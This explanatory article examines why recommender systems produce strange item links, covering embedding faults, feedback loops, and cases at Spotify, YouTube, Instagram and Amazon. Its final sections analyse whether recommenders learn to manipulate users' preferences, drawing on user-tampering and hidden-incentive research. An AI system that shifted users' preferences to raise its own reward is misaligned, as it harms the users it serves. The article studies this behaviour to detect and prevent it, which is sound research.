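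Engineers must still judge how heavily to count the blanks. In the Wikipedia test, accuracy also fell when the penalty was too strong. *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?* (2025) reports that engineers commonly give likes more weight than blanks and that earlier studies generally found this helpful. But EASE, a model that learns similarities between items directly, performs well without it. Copying another system's setting may therefore not prevent folding.

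Neural networks need more care because scoring every blank takes too much computation, so engineers usually train on a random sample of blanks. Krichene and colleagues developed a way to estimate the penalty over all pairs instead. Compared with sampling, their method improved accuracy by 33% on the English Wikipedia but by only 1.8% on the Simple English edition, which has 85,000 pages. They did not measure folding, but the difference suggests that small samples of blanks protect against it less well in large catalogues.

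Whether folding is a problem also depends on the stage of the system. Google considers it usually acceptable in a model that ranks candidates that an earlier stage has filtered for relevance, which seems reasonable if the filter works. An investigator should therefore look for folding in the retrieval stage first, since an unrelated item has to get through it before the ranking model can score it.

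### Hub items

Suppose the rain recording is among the nearest neighbours of the sourdough video, but also of a chess lesson, a car review and several hundred other videos. It may be a hub item, one that is a near neighbour of very many others because of the geometry of the space. Aucouturier and Pachet reported this problem in 2004 with software that compared the sound of music recordings. It kept returning a few songs that listeners did not find similar to the seed song.

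Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed that hubs are a general property of data with many dimensions. They counted how often each point appeared among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, but as the number of dimensions rose, a few points, the hubs, had very high counts while many had counts near zero. The hubs tended to be closest to the centre of the data.

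A calculation with invented data shows the size of the effect. It places 10,000 items at random in 100 dimensions, drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and lists each item's ten nearest neighbours. A typical item, whose squared distance from the centre is about 100, appears in two or three of the lists. An item with a squared distance of 72, closer to the centre than about 98% of the others, appears in almost 90. In three dimensions, both would appear in roughly ten.

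The cause is visible in the formula for the distance between two items x and y, measured from the centre:

(distance between x and y)² = |x|² + |y|² − 2(x · y)

The term |x|² is the same for every y, so an item x near the centre has its squared distance to every other item reduced by the same amount. With three dimensions and 10,000 items, every item has some close neighbours, and this reduction rarely decides which ones rank nearest. With 100 dimensions, nearly all items are about equally far apart, so a small reduction that applies everywhere is enough to put an item in many nearest-neighbour lists. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but it can also produce hubs when the items are spread unevenly around the origin.

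To test whether an item is a hub, an investigator counts how many top-ten lists contain it and compares that count with the counts for items with the same number of users. Without this comparison, an ordinary hit would look like a hub. A strong hub will often have failed the earlier comparison with matched seeds, because it is recommended after those seeds too. But some hubs are local. A recording that is central only among relaxing videos could appear after all of them and nothing else.

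The most direct repair requires closeness to hold in both directions. *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012) replaces the distance between two items with the probability that each is closer to the other than a random item would be. Suppose that, among 10,000 videos, a rain video is the 5th nearest to a sourdough video, but the sourdough video is only the 3,000th nearest to the rain video. Treating the two directions as independent gives the pair a score of 0.9995 × 0.70 = 0.70. A bread knife video that ranks 40th in one direction and 60th in the other scores 0.996 × 0.994 = 0.99, so it now ranks above the rain video. If the suspected link disappears under this rule while most sensible links remain, the geometry of the space probably caused it.

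### Cosine scores that depend on an arbitrary scale

Many systems measure how similar two items are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that this number can be arbitrary even when the model's predictions are sound.

The four-video example is enough to show this. Sourdough and chess had no viewers in common, and their embeddings were (1.41, 1.22) and (1.41, −1.22). The cosine of the angle between them is (2 − 1.5) ÷ (2 + 1.5) = 0.14, which is suitably low.

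We can divide the second number of every video by 10 and multiply the second number of every user by 10. Each prediction is a sum of products, and the two changes cancel, so the model recommends the same videos as before. But the embeddings of sourdough and chess are now (1.41, 0.12) and (1.41, −0.12), and their cosine is 0.99. If we rescale the first number this way instead, the cosine becomes −0.97. All three versions of the model make identical predictions for every user, but judged by cosine, the same two videos are unrelated in one version, nearly identical in another and nearly opposite in the third.

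Engineers usually add a penalty on large numbers to prevent the model from fitting noise, and the form of that penalty determines whether training leaves this freedom. Steck and colleagues analyse two common forms. If the penalty applies to the products of user and item lists, rescaling doesn't change it, and the cosines can take many values. In one extreme case, every item is similar only to itself. If the penalty applies to the user lists and the item lists separately, rescaling changes it, and training settles on one set of cosines. Those values are stable, but they aren't guaranteed to match what people mean by similar.

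The test requires no retraining. An investigator takes the model's predictions for all users and compares the two items' columns. In the example, the result is 0.14 however the embeddings are scaled, because rescaling does not change the predictions. If a link depends on a high cosine between embeddings but the items' predicted audiences barely overlap, the error is in the cosine. Engineers can fix this by comparing items' predicted audiences instead, or by training the model on cosine similarity, so that training uses the same measure as later comparisons.

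This fault affects "similar items" lists more than personal feeds. A feed that scores items by the dot product of user and item vectors never uses the cosine between two items, so the fault can't explain an odd link there.

### Items that share an embedding

A service with hundreds of millions of items may not be able to store a separate embedding for each. *Handling Large-scale Cardinality in building recommendation systems* (2024), which describes work at Uber, reports that removing customer and store identifiers harmed the recommendations, but including them all would greatly enlarge the model. A common compromise is hashing, in which a fixed formula turns each item's identifier into a row number in a smaller table of embeddings. Two items assigned to the same row share one embedding, even if they have little else in common.

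Such collisions are easy to estimate in advance. With n items and m rows, the fraction of items that share a row is about 1 − e^(−n/m). The table shows this fraction for a million items.

| Storage | Items that share their whole embedding | Pairs with the same embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One table of 1 million rows | 63% | about 500,000 |
| One table of 10 million rows | 9.5% | about 50,000 |
| Two tables of 1 million rows, with the item's two rows joined | almost none | about 0.5 |

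The last line shows a fix that adds little overhead. Two items can still collide in one table, but they share a full embedding only if they collide in both. The chance of that is one in a trillion for any given pair.

The more popular item usually dominates a shared row. If a sourdough video gets 99 clicks for every click on an obscure recording of rain, training will adjust the row almost entirely to fit people who watch baking videos, and the system will start recommending the rain recording to them. To check for this, an engineer can look up the row numbers of both items. A match does not prove that the collision caused the link, because a model that also uses titles, images or other features may be able to separate the two items anyway. The engineer can then change the hashing formula and retrain the model. If the collision caused the link, this should break it and create new links between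 other random pairs.

The coarse-to-fine content codes that YouTube and Kuaishou use for videos changed this problem in 2025 and 2026. Three codes with 1,000 options each would allow a billion combinations, but similar videos cluster in some of them. In the YouTube test, 3% of videos had no unique code. At that rate, a catalogue of a billion videos would have 30 million without one.

A collision between two such codes usually joins videos that resemble each other, so it is less likely to look absurd than a collision between two hashed identifiers. When it does join unrelated videos, the error is harder to recognise. For example, a sleep recording and a failed upload could receive similar codes if both show a static image with soft noise. These codes also draw on audience data, so an apparent coding error may be a real audience link.

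Videos are meant to share the coarse parts of their codes, so that the model can apply what it learned from older videos to new ones. An error in the first code can therefore create partial matches with a whole region of the catalogue instead of with one other video. To test for this, the investigator can recompute the codes from content alone and retrain the model. If the link appears only when the codes include audience data, the investigator should consider a shared audience as a possible cause. If it appears in both versions, the content codes need inspection.

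### Retraining the model

Several of these faults depend on chance, so retraining is a useful general test. Engineers retrain the model on the same data with a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. If the link vanishes, it was probably an artefact of one training run, but if it survives many seeds, it is caused by something in the data or by a systematic fault.

The test requires a comparison group, because ordinary links also vanish. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) trained three common types of matrix factorisation on five public datasets. Matrix factorisation is the family of models that includes the sourdough example. They trained each model ten times, changing only the random starting numbers, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the first run with those in the other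 nine runs. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either.

For musical artists on Last.fm, the index ranged from 0.62 to 0.73, depending on the type of model. For books on the BookCrossing site, where readers had rated very few of the 33,925 titles, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.47. An index of 0.17 means that two lists of ten share about three items. The lists of items recommended to users could be even less stable. On BookCrossing, the index for one model was 0.05, which means that two lists of ten shared about one book.

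Two lists of ten recommendations with an index of 0.5 still share six or seven items, so Gabbolini and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that an index below 0.5 means more than half of the items change. But the lists are unstable enough that a single retraining is almost useless as a test.

The study also found that unpopular items were much less stable than popular ones. Training adjusts an item's numbers each time it processes a recorded engagement with that item, so an item with few engagements stays closer to its random starting point. Many suspicious links involve obscure items, which are likely to be unstable whether or not the link has a real basis.

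Sound links can also vanish when a model is retrained, so an investigator can track control links for comparison, using items that are as popular as the suspected pair and that raters consider related. Suppose control links survive 60% of retrainings and known artefacts survive 10%. If the suspected link vanishes in one retraining, that result is only 2.25 times as likely for an artefact as for a sound link (0.9 ÷ 0.4). If it survives just one of ten retrainings, the result is about 250 times as likely for an artefact. But if the items are so obscure that sound links between them survive only 20% of the time, the same result is only about 1.4 times as likely for an artefact, and the test barely distinguishes the two. Recording the linked item's rank in each run also helps, because a fall from 10th place to 11th would otherwise count as a disappearance if only the top ten are checked.

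Survival has several possible meanings, since a new seed does not change everything that could be wrong.

| Fault | Likely effect of new starting numbers | Change that should remove the link |
|---|---|---|
| Folding | The overlap often moves to other groups | More weight on blanks, with enough dimensions |
| Hub item | The same item may remain near the centre | A rule that requires closeness in both directions |
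| Arbitrary cosine | The score may change, unless the method has no random start | Comparing predicted audiences |
| Hash collision | The link stays, because the formula is the same | A new hashing formula |
| Faulty content code | The link stays, because the code is the same | Recomputing the codes |

Engineers should therefore vary the hashing formula, the sample of blanks and the item codes as well as the starting numbers, ideally one at a time. Exact singular value decomposition has no random start, so a new seed would not change its result. Engineers who use it can instead change the number of dimensions or train on random subsets of users.

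Gabbolini and colleagues also reduce instability by building each item's embedding partly from those of its nearest neighbours in the raw data. This raised the index of the least stable model from 0.17 to 0.42 for books and from 0.36 to 0.95 for films. An investigator should probably not use this version of the model to decide whether a link is real, because it makes the embeddings follow overlaps in the raw data by design. A link that a few users created by chance could become more stable even though the evidence for it is no stronger.

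### Two songs on Spotify

The best-known suspected error of this kind involves the American band Galaxie 500. Its song "Strange" was never a single or especially popular, yet it became the band's most played track on Spotify by a wide margin. Damon Krukowski, a former member, described the puzzle on his blog in June 2018. Stereogum's *Why Is The Obscure B-Side “Harness Your Hopes” Pavement’s Top Song* describes what followed.

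Glenn McDonald, Spotify's "data alchemist", found that the rise began in January 2017, the same month Spotify turned autoplay on by default. Autoplay continues with similar music when the listener's own choice ends. According to Krukowski's account of their conversation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gen X parents, Gen Z kids rejoice*, the software calculated similarity using many acoustic categories. Krukowski inferred that it had picked "Strange" because the song resembled other bands' songs more than any other Galaxie 500 track did. He noted that "Strange" was a little faster and louder than most of the band's songs, with a steadier beat and a more predictable structure.

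The band Pavement had a similar surprise when "Harness Your Hopes", a B-side from 1999, became its top song on Spotify. The song had over 28 million plays when Stereogum wrote about it, seven million more than the band's 1990s hit "Cut Your Hair". Stephen Malkmus, who wrote the song, had heard that a playlist was responsible. Stereogum checked archived copies of Pavement's Spotify page and found that the song was missing from the list of popular tracks until 2017, when it jumped to the top.

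The evidence is stronger for "Strange" than for "Harness Your Hopes". When Stereogum asked, Spotify confirmed "the accuracies of Glenn's statements" on Krukowski's blog but refused an interview. The company has therefore supported the date of the rise and the change to autoplay for "Strange". McDonald wanted to see more data before judging the wider effect of autoplay. Spotify has made no comparable statement about "Harness Your Hopes", so the only evidence is the archived pages and the matching year. The song's later success is even harder to attribute, because the Los Angeles Times credits both Spotify and TikTok, where the song became a meme. It had reached 148 million plays on Spotify alone by the time it was certified gold.

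"Strange" is plausibly a hub item, but nobody has shown that it is. One would expect a song that resembles many other bands' songs to sit near the centre of an acoustic space. Testing this would require counting how many songs had "Strange" among their nearest neighbours and comparing that with the count for other songs of similar popularity. Neither McDonald's reported account nor Spotify's confirmation includes such a count.

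The known facts also fit a weaker explanation, that "Strange" outranked the band's other songs only because it was the most typical one in a small catalogue. Suppose the average song appears in 10 top-ten lists, "Strange" in 15, and the band's other songs in 5 each. "Strange" would not be a hub by any reasonable standard, but autoplay would start it three times as often as any other Galaxie 500 song. Listeners who discovered the band this way might then play "Strange" again, which would widen the gap. The similarity might even be accurate, in which case the measure made no error.

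Spotify could test the role of autoplay with old listening data. Some listeners had already turned autoplay on before it became the default in January 2017. If autoplay caused the rise of "Strange", the song should have been unusually popular among them before that change, and listeners who kept autoplay off afterwards should have shown little or no early rise. An outsider could take a random sample of bands and use archived pages to check whether their top songs changed more often in early 2017 than in other periods. Without that comparison, the two songs remain examples that people noticed because they were unusual, and many other bands' rankings may have shifted in the same months for unrelated reasons.

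## Tracing a link to a shared audience

If errors in similarity don't explain a suspected link, the next possible explanation is a shared audience. The shared group can be small, because 1% of an item's audience can determine what the other 99% see next.

### How a small group joins two items for everyone

Suppose 10,000 people watch the sourdough video in a week. Of these, 9,900 go on to watch thousands of different things. Their most common next choice is the bread knife comparison, which 400 of them watch once each. The other 100 people bake at night and play the rain recording while the dough rises, five times each that week. The rain recording therefore gets 500 plays and the knife comparison gets 400. A system that counts plays will rank the rain recording first, although four times as many people chose the knife comparison.

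The link can then spread to everyone else in four steps:

1. The night bakers engage with both videos, and training on the log moves the two embeddings closer together.
2. The system recommends the rain recording to people whose histories resemble the bakers' histories. Anyone who has watched the sourdough video already resembles them a little, so this includes many of the other 9,900.
3. Some of these people play it, perhaps out of curiosity or because it happens to be bedtime.
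4. The log now contains more people who used both videos, so the next round of training strengthens the link.

### When the loop grows and when it dies out

A simple recurrence shows what decides the outcome:

x next week = g + c × m × x this week

Let x be the number of people who play both videos in a week, and g the number who do so unprompted. For each of the x people in this week's log, the system shows the link m times next week, and c is the share of those showings that end in a play. Each week, the system shows the link at most once to each of the 10,000 viewers. We set g to 100 and m to 20, and the night bakers all leave after week 10. The table gives x for two values of c.

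| Week | 3% of showings end in a play | 6% of showings end in a play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 160 | 220 |
| 3 | 196 | 364 |
| 5 | 231 | 700 |
| 10 | 248 | 700 |
| 11 (bakers gone) | 149 | 600 |
| 15 | 19 | 600 |
| 20 | 2 | 600 |

The product c × m works like the reproduction number of an infection. At 3%, the product is 0.6, so each person who uses both videos brings in fewer than one other person the following week. The link levels off near 250 people and fades once the bakers leave. At 6%, the product is 1.2, and the link grows until every sourdough viewer sees it, then sustains itself without the bakers. The threshold is 5%, where the product is 1.

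An investigator who examined the second case in week 20 would find 600 shared users and no trace of the people who started the link. Even in the first case, the recommendation brought in about 60% of the shared users in week 10, so the lift overstates independent interest by a factor of about 2.5.

The recurrence leaves out several things that can slow a real loop. Viewers who have already heard the rain recording may ignore it, other items compete for the same slot, and some systems count an ignored recommendation as evidence against the link. But c can also rise, because people may come to like what they see often. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that assumes fixed tastes while its users' tastes drift toward whatever it recommends. It proves that under certain conditions the algorithm still learns what the population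 prefers. The result depends heavily on how much the algorithm explores, and versions that mostly repeat what has worked can push users' tastes apart. In the sourdough example, a drift from 3% to 6% would mean the link no longer depends on the bakers. The analysis is mathematical, so it shows that such a drift is possible, but not how common it is.

Neither the recurrence nor Lankireddy and colleagues' model rewards the recommender for later engagement. So a myopic learner, one trained only on the immediate response to each recommendation, can produce a link that grows, continues without the people who started it and changes what users like. Growth and persistence are therefore poor evidence of a learned strategy.

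Investigators can often use the logs to identify the group behind a link. They can recalculate the lift using only people who reached both items through search, subscriptions or outside links. Engineers can retrain the model without the 100 users who contributed most to the overlap, then compare it with a model retrained without 100 equally active users chosen at random. If the link disappears only in the model without the top contributors, it depends on that small group.

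This test fails once the loop has become self-sustaining, because the founders have gone by then. In that case, the company can hide the link from a random sample of viewers for a few weeks and count how many still use both items. In the example, about 1% of the sample would do so in week 10, because the bakers were still active, but almost nobody would in week 20.

### Videos of children on YouTube

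In 2019, Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society came across a case in which the small group was dangerous. They were studying YouTube's influence in Brazil and wanted to know whether the site's recommendations lead viewers toward steadily more extreme material, a claim best known from studies of political videos. The New York Times reported their findings in *On YouTube's Digital Playground, an Open Gate for Pedophiles*, and the NZ Herald carried the full article.

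The team's server opened a video, followed YouTube's top recommendations, and repeated this thousands of times to map where they led. The researchers also followed the recommendations on channel pages. YouTube says people rarely click these, but the team used them to control for random variation in the video recommendations.

The disturbing routes began with sexually themed videos. In many cases the recommendations increasingly emphasized youth, then suddenly switched almost entirely to videos of children. The individual videos could be innocent, and some were home movies that families had posted without knowing who would watch. A ten-year-old girl in Brazil and a friend uploaded a video that reached 400,000 views, which frightened the girl's mother.

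Kaiser told the newspaper, "It's YouTube's algorithm that connects these channels." According to the article, Córdova recognised the pattern from her earlier research on how pornography spreads online. The algorithm had partly learned from users who went looking for such images, and it now recommended family videos to other people with the same interest.

YouTube denied that its recommendations had a rabbit hole effect. Jennifer O'Connor, its product director for trust and safety, said it wasn't clear that the system took viewers in one direction or another, but that the company wanted to be more cautious with children. YouTube had already disabled comments on many videos of children that February, after reports that predators were using them to direct one another to material. After the newspaper alerted it to the new findings, YouTube removed several videos and left many others up. Some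 of the links between videos also disappeared immediately, which YouTube attributed to routine adjustments.

YouTube could automatically identify videos of children, but it declined to turn off recommendations for all of them. It said recommendations were the largest source of traffic and that creators relied on them. It promised instead to limit recommendations of videos it judged to put children at risk. MIT Technology Review's *YouTube’s algorithm makes it easy for pedophiles to find more videos* notes that the company was particularly worried about family vloggers, some of whom had millions of followers.

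Kaiser's claim that "the algorithm connects them" is convincing, because the families had no reason to associate their videos with sexual ones and nobody has suggested that a YouTube employee did so. But the claim is compatible with an error in similarity, a shared audience or a strategy. A shared audience has the best support, because the February reports had already shown that there was a group whose members watched videos of children intensively and helped each other find more. The recurrence shows how such a group could shape the recommendations that other people receive. YouTube could have tested this explanation by checking in its logs whether the links depended on a small number of very active viewers.

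The gradual progression toward younger people need not be planned, since a myopic learner would also produce it. If each video on a route shares viewers with the next, a server that always follows the top recommendation will travel a long way from its starting point, even if the first and last videos have no viewers in common. A myopic learner would also produce routes that get stuck. If one group watches hundreds of similar videos, the nearest neighbours of each are others in the same set, so the server keeps receiving more of them.

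The published account omits how many routes ended at videos of children and what happened when the server started from unrelated videos, so the strength of the link is unknown. The number of people who followed such routes is also uncertain. If 30% of the remaining viewers follow each of six successive recommendations, fewer than 1 in 1,000 reach the end, whereas the server always does. The 400,000 views show that the system sent one home video to a very large audience, but not how those viewers arrived or why they watched.

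### Instagram and the New Mexico judgment

In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of Instagram with researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The investigation found that the recommender helped connect networks of accounts that traded in child sexual abuse material. Test accounts that came into contact with such a network soon received recommendations for other accounts in it. In its own report, the Stanford team named the recommender as one reason these networks succeeded on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, said it had set up an internal task force and had been removing such networks.

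The test accounts had almost no history of their own, so the system must have relied mainly on what it had learned from other users. This makes co-engagement the likely cause. Automated content checks would have had less evidence to use, because people in such networks have good reason to disguise what they post.

Internal evidence came from a lawsuit that New Mexico filed against Meta in December 2023. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, found that Meta's systems recommend children's accounts to adult predators, and predators' accounts to children, when they predict that this will lead to engagement. The judgment cites a June 2019 Meta test in which users who followed minors received recommendations for similar accounts. According to the same internal document, teenagers made up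 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers". In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the feature that suggests people a user may know was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

These figures matter because the company produced them from data that outsiders can't see, but they are hard to interpret without a baseline. The judgment does not include the share of teenagers among the people recommended to other adults. If it was 5%, groomers were recommended teenagers at about five times the normal rate, but if it was 25%, the rates were nearly the same. The 80% figure comes from one employee's chat message, and it may partly reflect how many connections of every kind the feature creates.

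The testimony fits a system that predicts interests accurately and has no rule against serving a sexual interest in children. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the court that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests", including that one. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, said that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments when it could have measured long-term value. If so, the company's tests gave little weight to slow changes in users, which makes a learned strategy somewhat less likely.

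According to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state sued over how Meta designed and maintained its products because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what users post. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, mostly for treatment.

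The judge refused to order changes to the algorithm. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as obstacles. But he prohibited Facebook and Instagram from recommending any account that belongs to a user under 18, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*. YouTube had declined to take a similar step in 2019. The ban removes the dangerous recommendations without requiring anyone to determine how the system learned them, but it works only if the company knows which users are minors.

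Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that the decree lasts five years. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) adds that the required measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta said it would appeal, and the state's attorney general expected the appeal to take months or years. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty in a separate lawsuit, which the state had filed in 2021 (Los Angeles Times, *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy*, 2026).

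### Bomb ingredients on Amazon

An alarming link can also come from a harmless audience. In September 2017, days after a bomb partly exploded on a London Underground train, Britain's Channel 4 News reported that Amazon's "frequently bought together" suggestions led shoppers from one bomb ingredient to others. Many news organisations repeated the story. Amazon said it would review its website to make sure it presented such products appropriately.

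Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, argued in a reply on his blog, *Anatomy of a Moral Panic*, that the buyers were hobbyists with lawful uses for the products. He wrote that an item the coverage treated as potential shrapnel was ordinary equipment for the same hobby. He accused news organisations of spreading a frightening claim without asking who normally buys these products.

An example with invented figures supports him. Suppose 500 customers bought two of the products in a year, when chance would predict 20, giving a lift of 25. If five of the 500 were planning an attack, removing them would lower the lift to 24.75. The shop would still make the same suggestion, so those five can't be its cause. Dangerous buyers could account for the link only if they made up a large part of the overlap. That would mean hundreds of people were making bombs with products from a shop that had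 their names and addresses, which would have come to light in other ways.

Cegłowski did not have Amazon's purchase records, so his explanation is also an inference. It is a good one because hobbyists are numerous and have an obvious reason to buy the products together. It is much harder to think of an innocent group that would watch sexual videos and then seek out strangers' home movies of children, and there was independent evidence of a group that was not innocent. The recommendations look equally sinister in both cases, so the strength of each explanation depends on what investigators know about the audience.

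The Amazon products might not count as unrelated, since raters recruited from the products' customers would probably have recognised the set immediately. Whether Amazon should show the suggestion is a separate question, because a list that hobbyists created could still help the rare buyer who means harm.

### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

Most of these cases lack an experiment, so nobody can say how much the recommender changed people's behaviour and how much it responded to what they already did. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) offers better evidence from a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

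The test ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of users to the campaign and left the rest as a control group. When a user in the campaign group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the reminder videos' scores. The bonus did not guarantee that a reminder would appear, and it stopped once the user received one. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 people from each group. In the campaign group, 18.48% received a reminder, compared with 2.26% of the control group.

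The campaign group used the app more than the control group did, the opposite of the campaign's stated effect. The table shows the size of the difference.

| Measure | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% |
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | about +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Live-stream viewing | no clear effect | no clear effect |

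These averages include the large majority who never saw a reminder. For people who saw one because of the campaign, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% and total use by 13.5%. That is a large response to one clip of under thirty seconds in a feed of about 400 videos a day. The analysis treats each user's days as separate observations, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But even if every user had behaved identically on all eight days, the increases in total and late-night use would still be clearly distinguishable from chance.

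Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender. On their account, the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity material, so it rarely showed them any and got little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign forced the system to show them this material. Their responses entered the training data, and the system kept recommending related material after the bonus ended.

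The changes in the feed give this account some support. In the campaign week, games gained 3.85% relative to their normal share of recommendations, anime gained 2.19% and celebrity entertainment gained 1.46%, while books lost 2.42%. The gain for games persisted over the next eight weeks, but the gain for celebrity entertainment fell to 0.58%. Categories generally gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment. Similarity of subject does not easily explain why a bedtime reminder would lead to video games, or why music and dance lost share even though several of the celebrities were singers or dancers. The pattern makes more sense if the system was following the habits of a shared audience.

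Luo and colleagues also considered whether the clips had acted as advertisements for celebrities. They argue that this should have made people more willing to watch the related categories in particular. Instead, users played a larger share of what the system offered in almost every category, and the increase did not depend on how the categories were related to the celebrities. There was also no effect on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control. This counts against a general rise in enthusiasm for the platform.

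Another possible explanation is that the platform's ranking takes account of the time of day. If games do better at 2 a.m. than at noon, people who stay up later will see more games even if the system has learned nothing new about them. Comparing the two groups' recommendations at the same hour would help separate this explanation from learning. The evidence that the effect was largest among people with moderate earlier exposure to celebrity videos is weak, because the differences between exposure groups were not statistically significant. The experiment establishes that the campaign raised engagement for weeks. It also supports the claim that the recommender adapted, but the researchers inferred this from the feed and did not observe changes inside the model.

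If their account is right, this was unintended adaptation. People at the platform chose to promote the clips, which the recommender's own ranking had seldom shown. The recommender then learned from the responses as it would from any others. This only required predicting what people would watch next, so a myopic learner could have produced the whole pattern. Luo and colleagues also describe the campaign as revealing tastes that people already had, whereas a strategy would have to change users or the audience.

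Even so, some users may have gotten used to staying up late. That change would still be a side effect unless their later viewing helped determine what the system recommended. The platform could check this by training the model with and without data on which clips kept people coming back over several weeks.

The platform's managers could also create the missing connection. Luo and colleagues suggest that companies could use campaigns like this one to discover hidden tastes, and they acknowledge that this conflicts with protecting users' sleep. If managers kept only the campaigns that raised usage over two months, they would select for whatever keeps people awake, even if the recommender itself optimized only for the next video.

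## Working out whether the system could learn a strategy

A recommender that predicts only the next response can strengthen an odd link for months, as the example of the night bakers showed. A system can learn a strategy only if its recommendations change users or the audience, that change affects later engagement, and training or the choice between versions takes that later engagement into account. An investigator can often tell from the system's design whether these conditions hold. If any of them fails, the system can't learn a strategy, and the company can skip the slow experiments that would otherwise come next.

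### Tracing the path from recommendation to reward

A causal influence diagram shows the causal relationships around a system that makes decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) builds these diagrams from three kinds of node. Decision nodes are choices the system makes, such as which post to show. Utility nodes are quantities the system is trained to increase, such as clicks. Structure nodes are everything else that matters, including the user's opinions. An arrow means that one node affects another, and the arrows never form a loop.

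The system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to a utility node. For a recommender, the chain to look for is:

recommendation now → user's preferences afterwards → later engagement → reward

Everitt and colleagues prove that without such a chain the incentive can't exist, whatever the numbers are. With the chain, some numbers would create the incentive, but the real ones may not, so the diagram alone can't show that a system has it.

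Their exact definition compares two expected rewards. The first is the reward from the best policy (rule for choosing recommendations). The second is the reward if that policy's recommendation stayed the same but the user had the preferences that a different recommendation would have produced. If the two rewards differ under every best policy, the system has an incentive to control preferences.

In an invented example, a user clicks a familiar item 40% of the time and an unrelated item 10% of the time, but seeing the unrelated item first raises the next click rate on the familiar one to 44%. Over two recommendations, showing the familiar item twice yields 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 expected clicks. Starting with the unrelated item yields 0.10 + 0.44 = 0.54, so the best policy shows the familiar item twice. If we keep the first 0.40 but give the user the preferences that the unrelated item would have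 produced, the total becomes 0.84. Because this differs from 0.80, the incentive exists, even though the only way to act on it loses more clicks than it gains. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives.

The definition leaves out side effects, such as a new habit that doesn't affect the reward, even if every best policy would produce it.

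Everitt and colleagues also show how engineers could remove the recommender's incentive to change users' opinions. In their example, the recommender chooses posts, the posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions affect clicks. Engineers could reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, rather than actual clicks. The recommender would still be rewarded for showing posts the user already likes, but not for changing the user's opinions. This approach fails if the separate model learned from people whom earlier posts had already influenced. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. Commercial logs contain little data of that kind, because most responses in them follow a long series of other recommendations.

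Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw the diagram for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. These systems summarise each user's recent behaviour, for example as clicks per category over the last hour and the last day. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for interests that the records don't capture. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to those interests, because what people read can change what they care about.

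"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" defines user tampering as a recommender changing a user's preferences because this raises its later reward. In the paper's simulation, a standard learning algorithm did this. In the paper's diagram, a recommendation affects the user's interests one step later, so that change can affect only later rewards. If training counts only the reward for the current recommendation, it doesn't reward that recommendation for changing the user's interests.

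The diagram's accuracy depends on how well we understand the system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that it may be unclear which nodes and arrows to include for a particular training set-up. A common mistake would be to draw the ranking model but leave out the company's process for tuning it.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

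*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides more precise terms. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's users or their behaviour caused by the system's own outputs. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the system's measured performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would acquire the behaviour it favours more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

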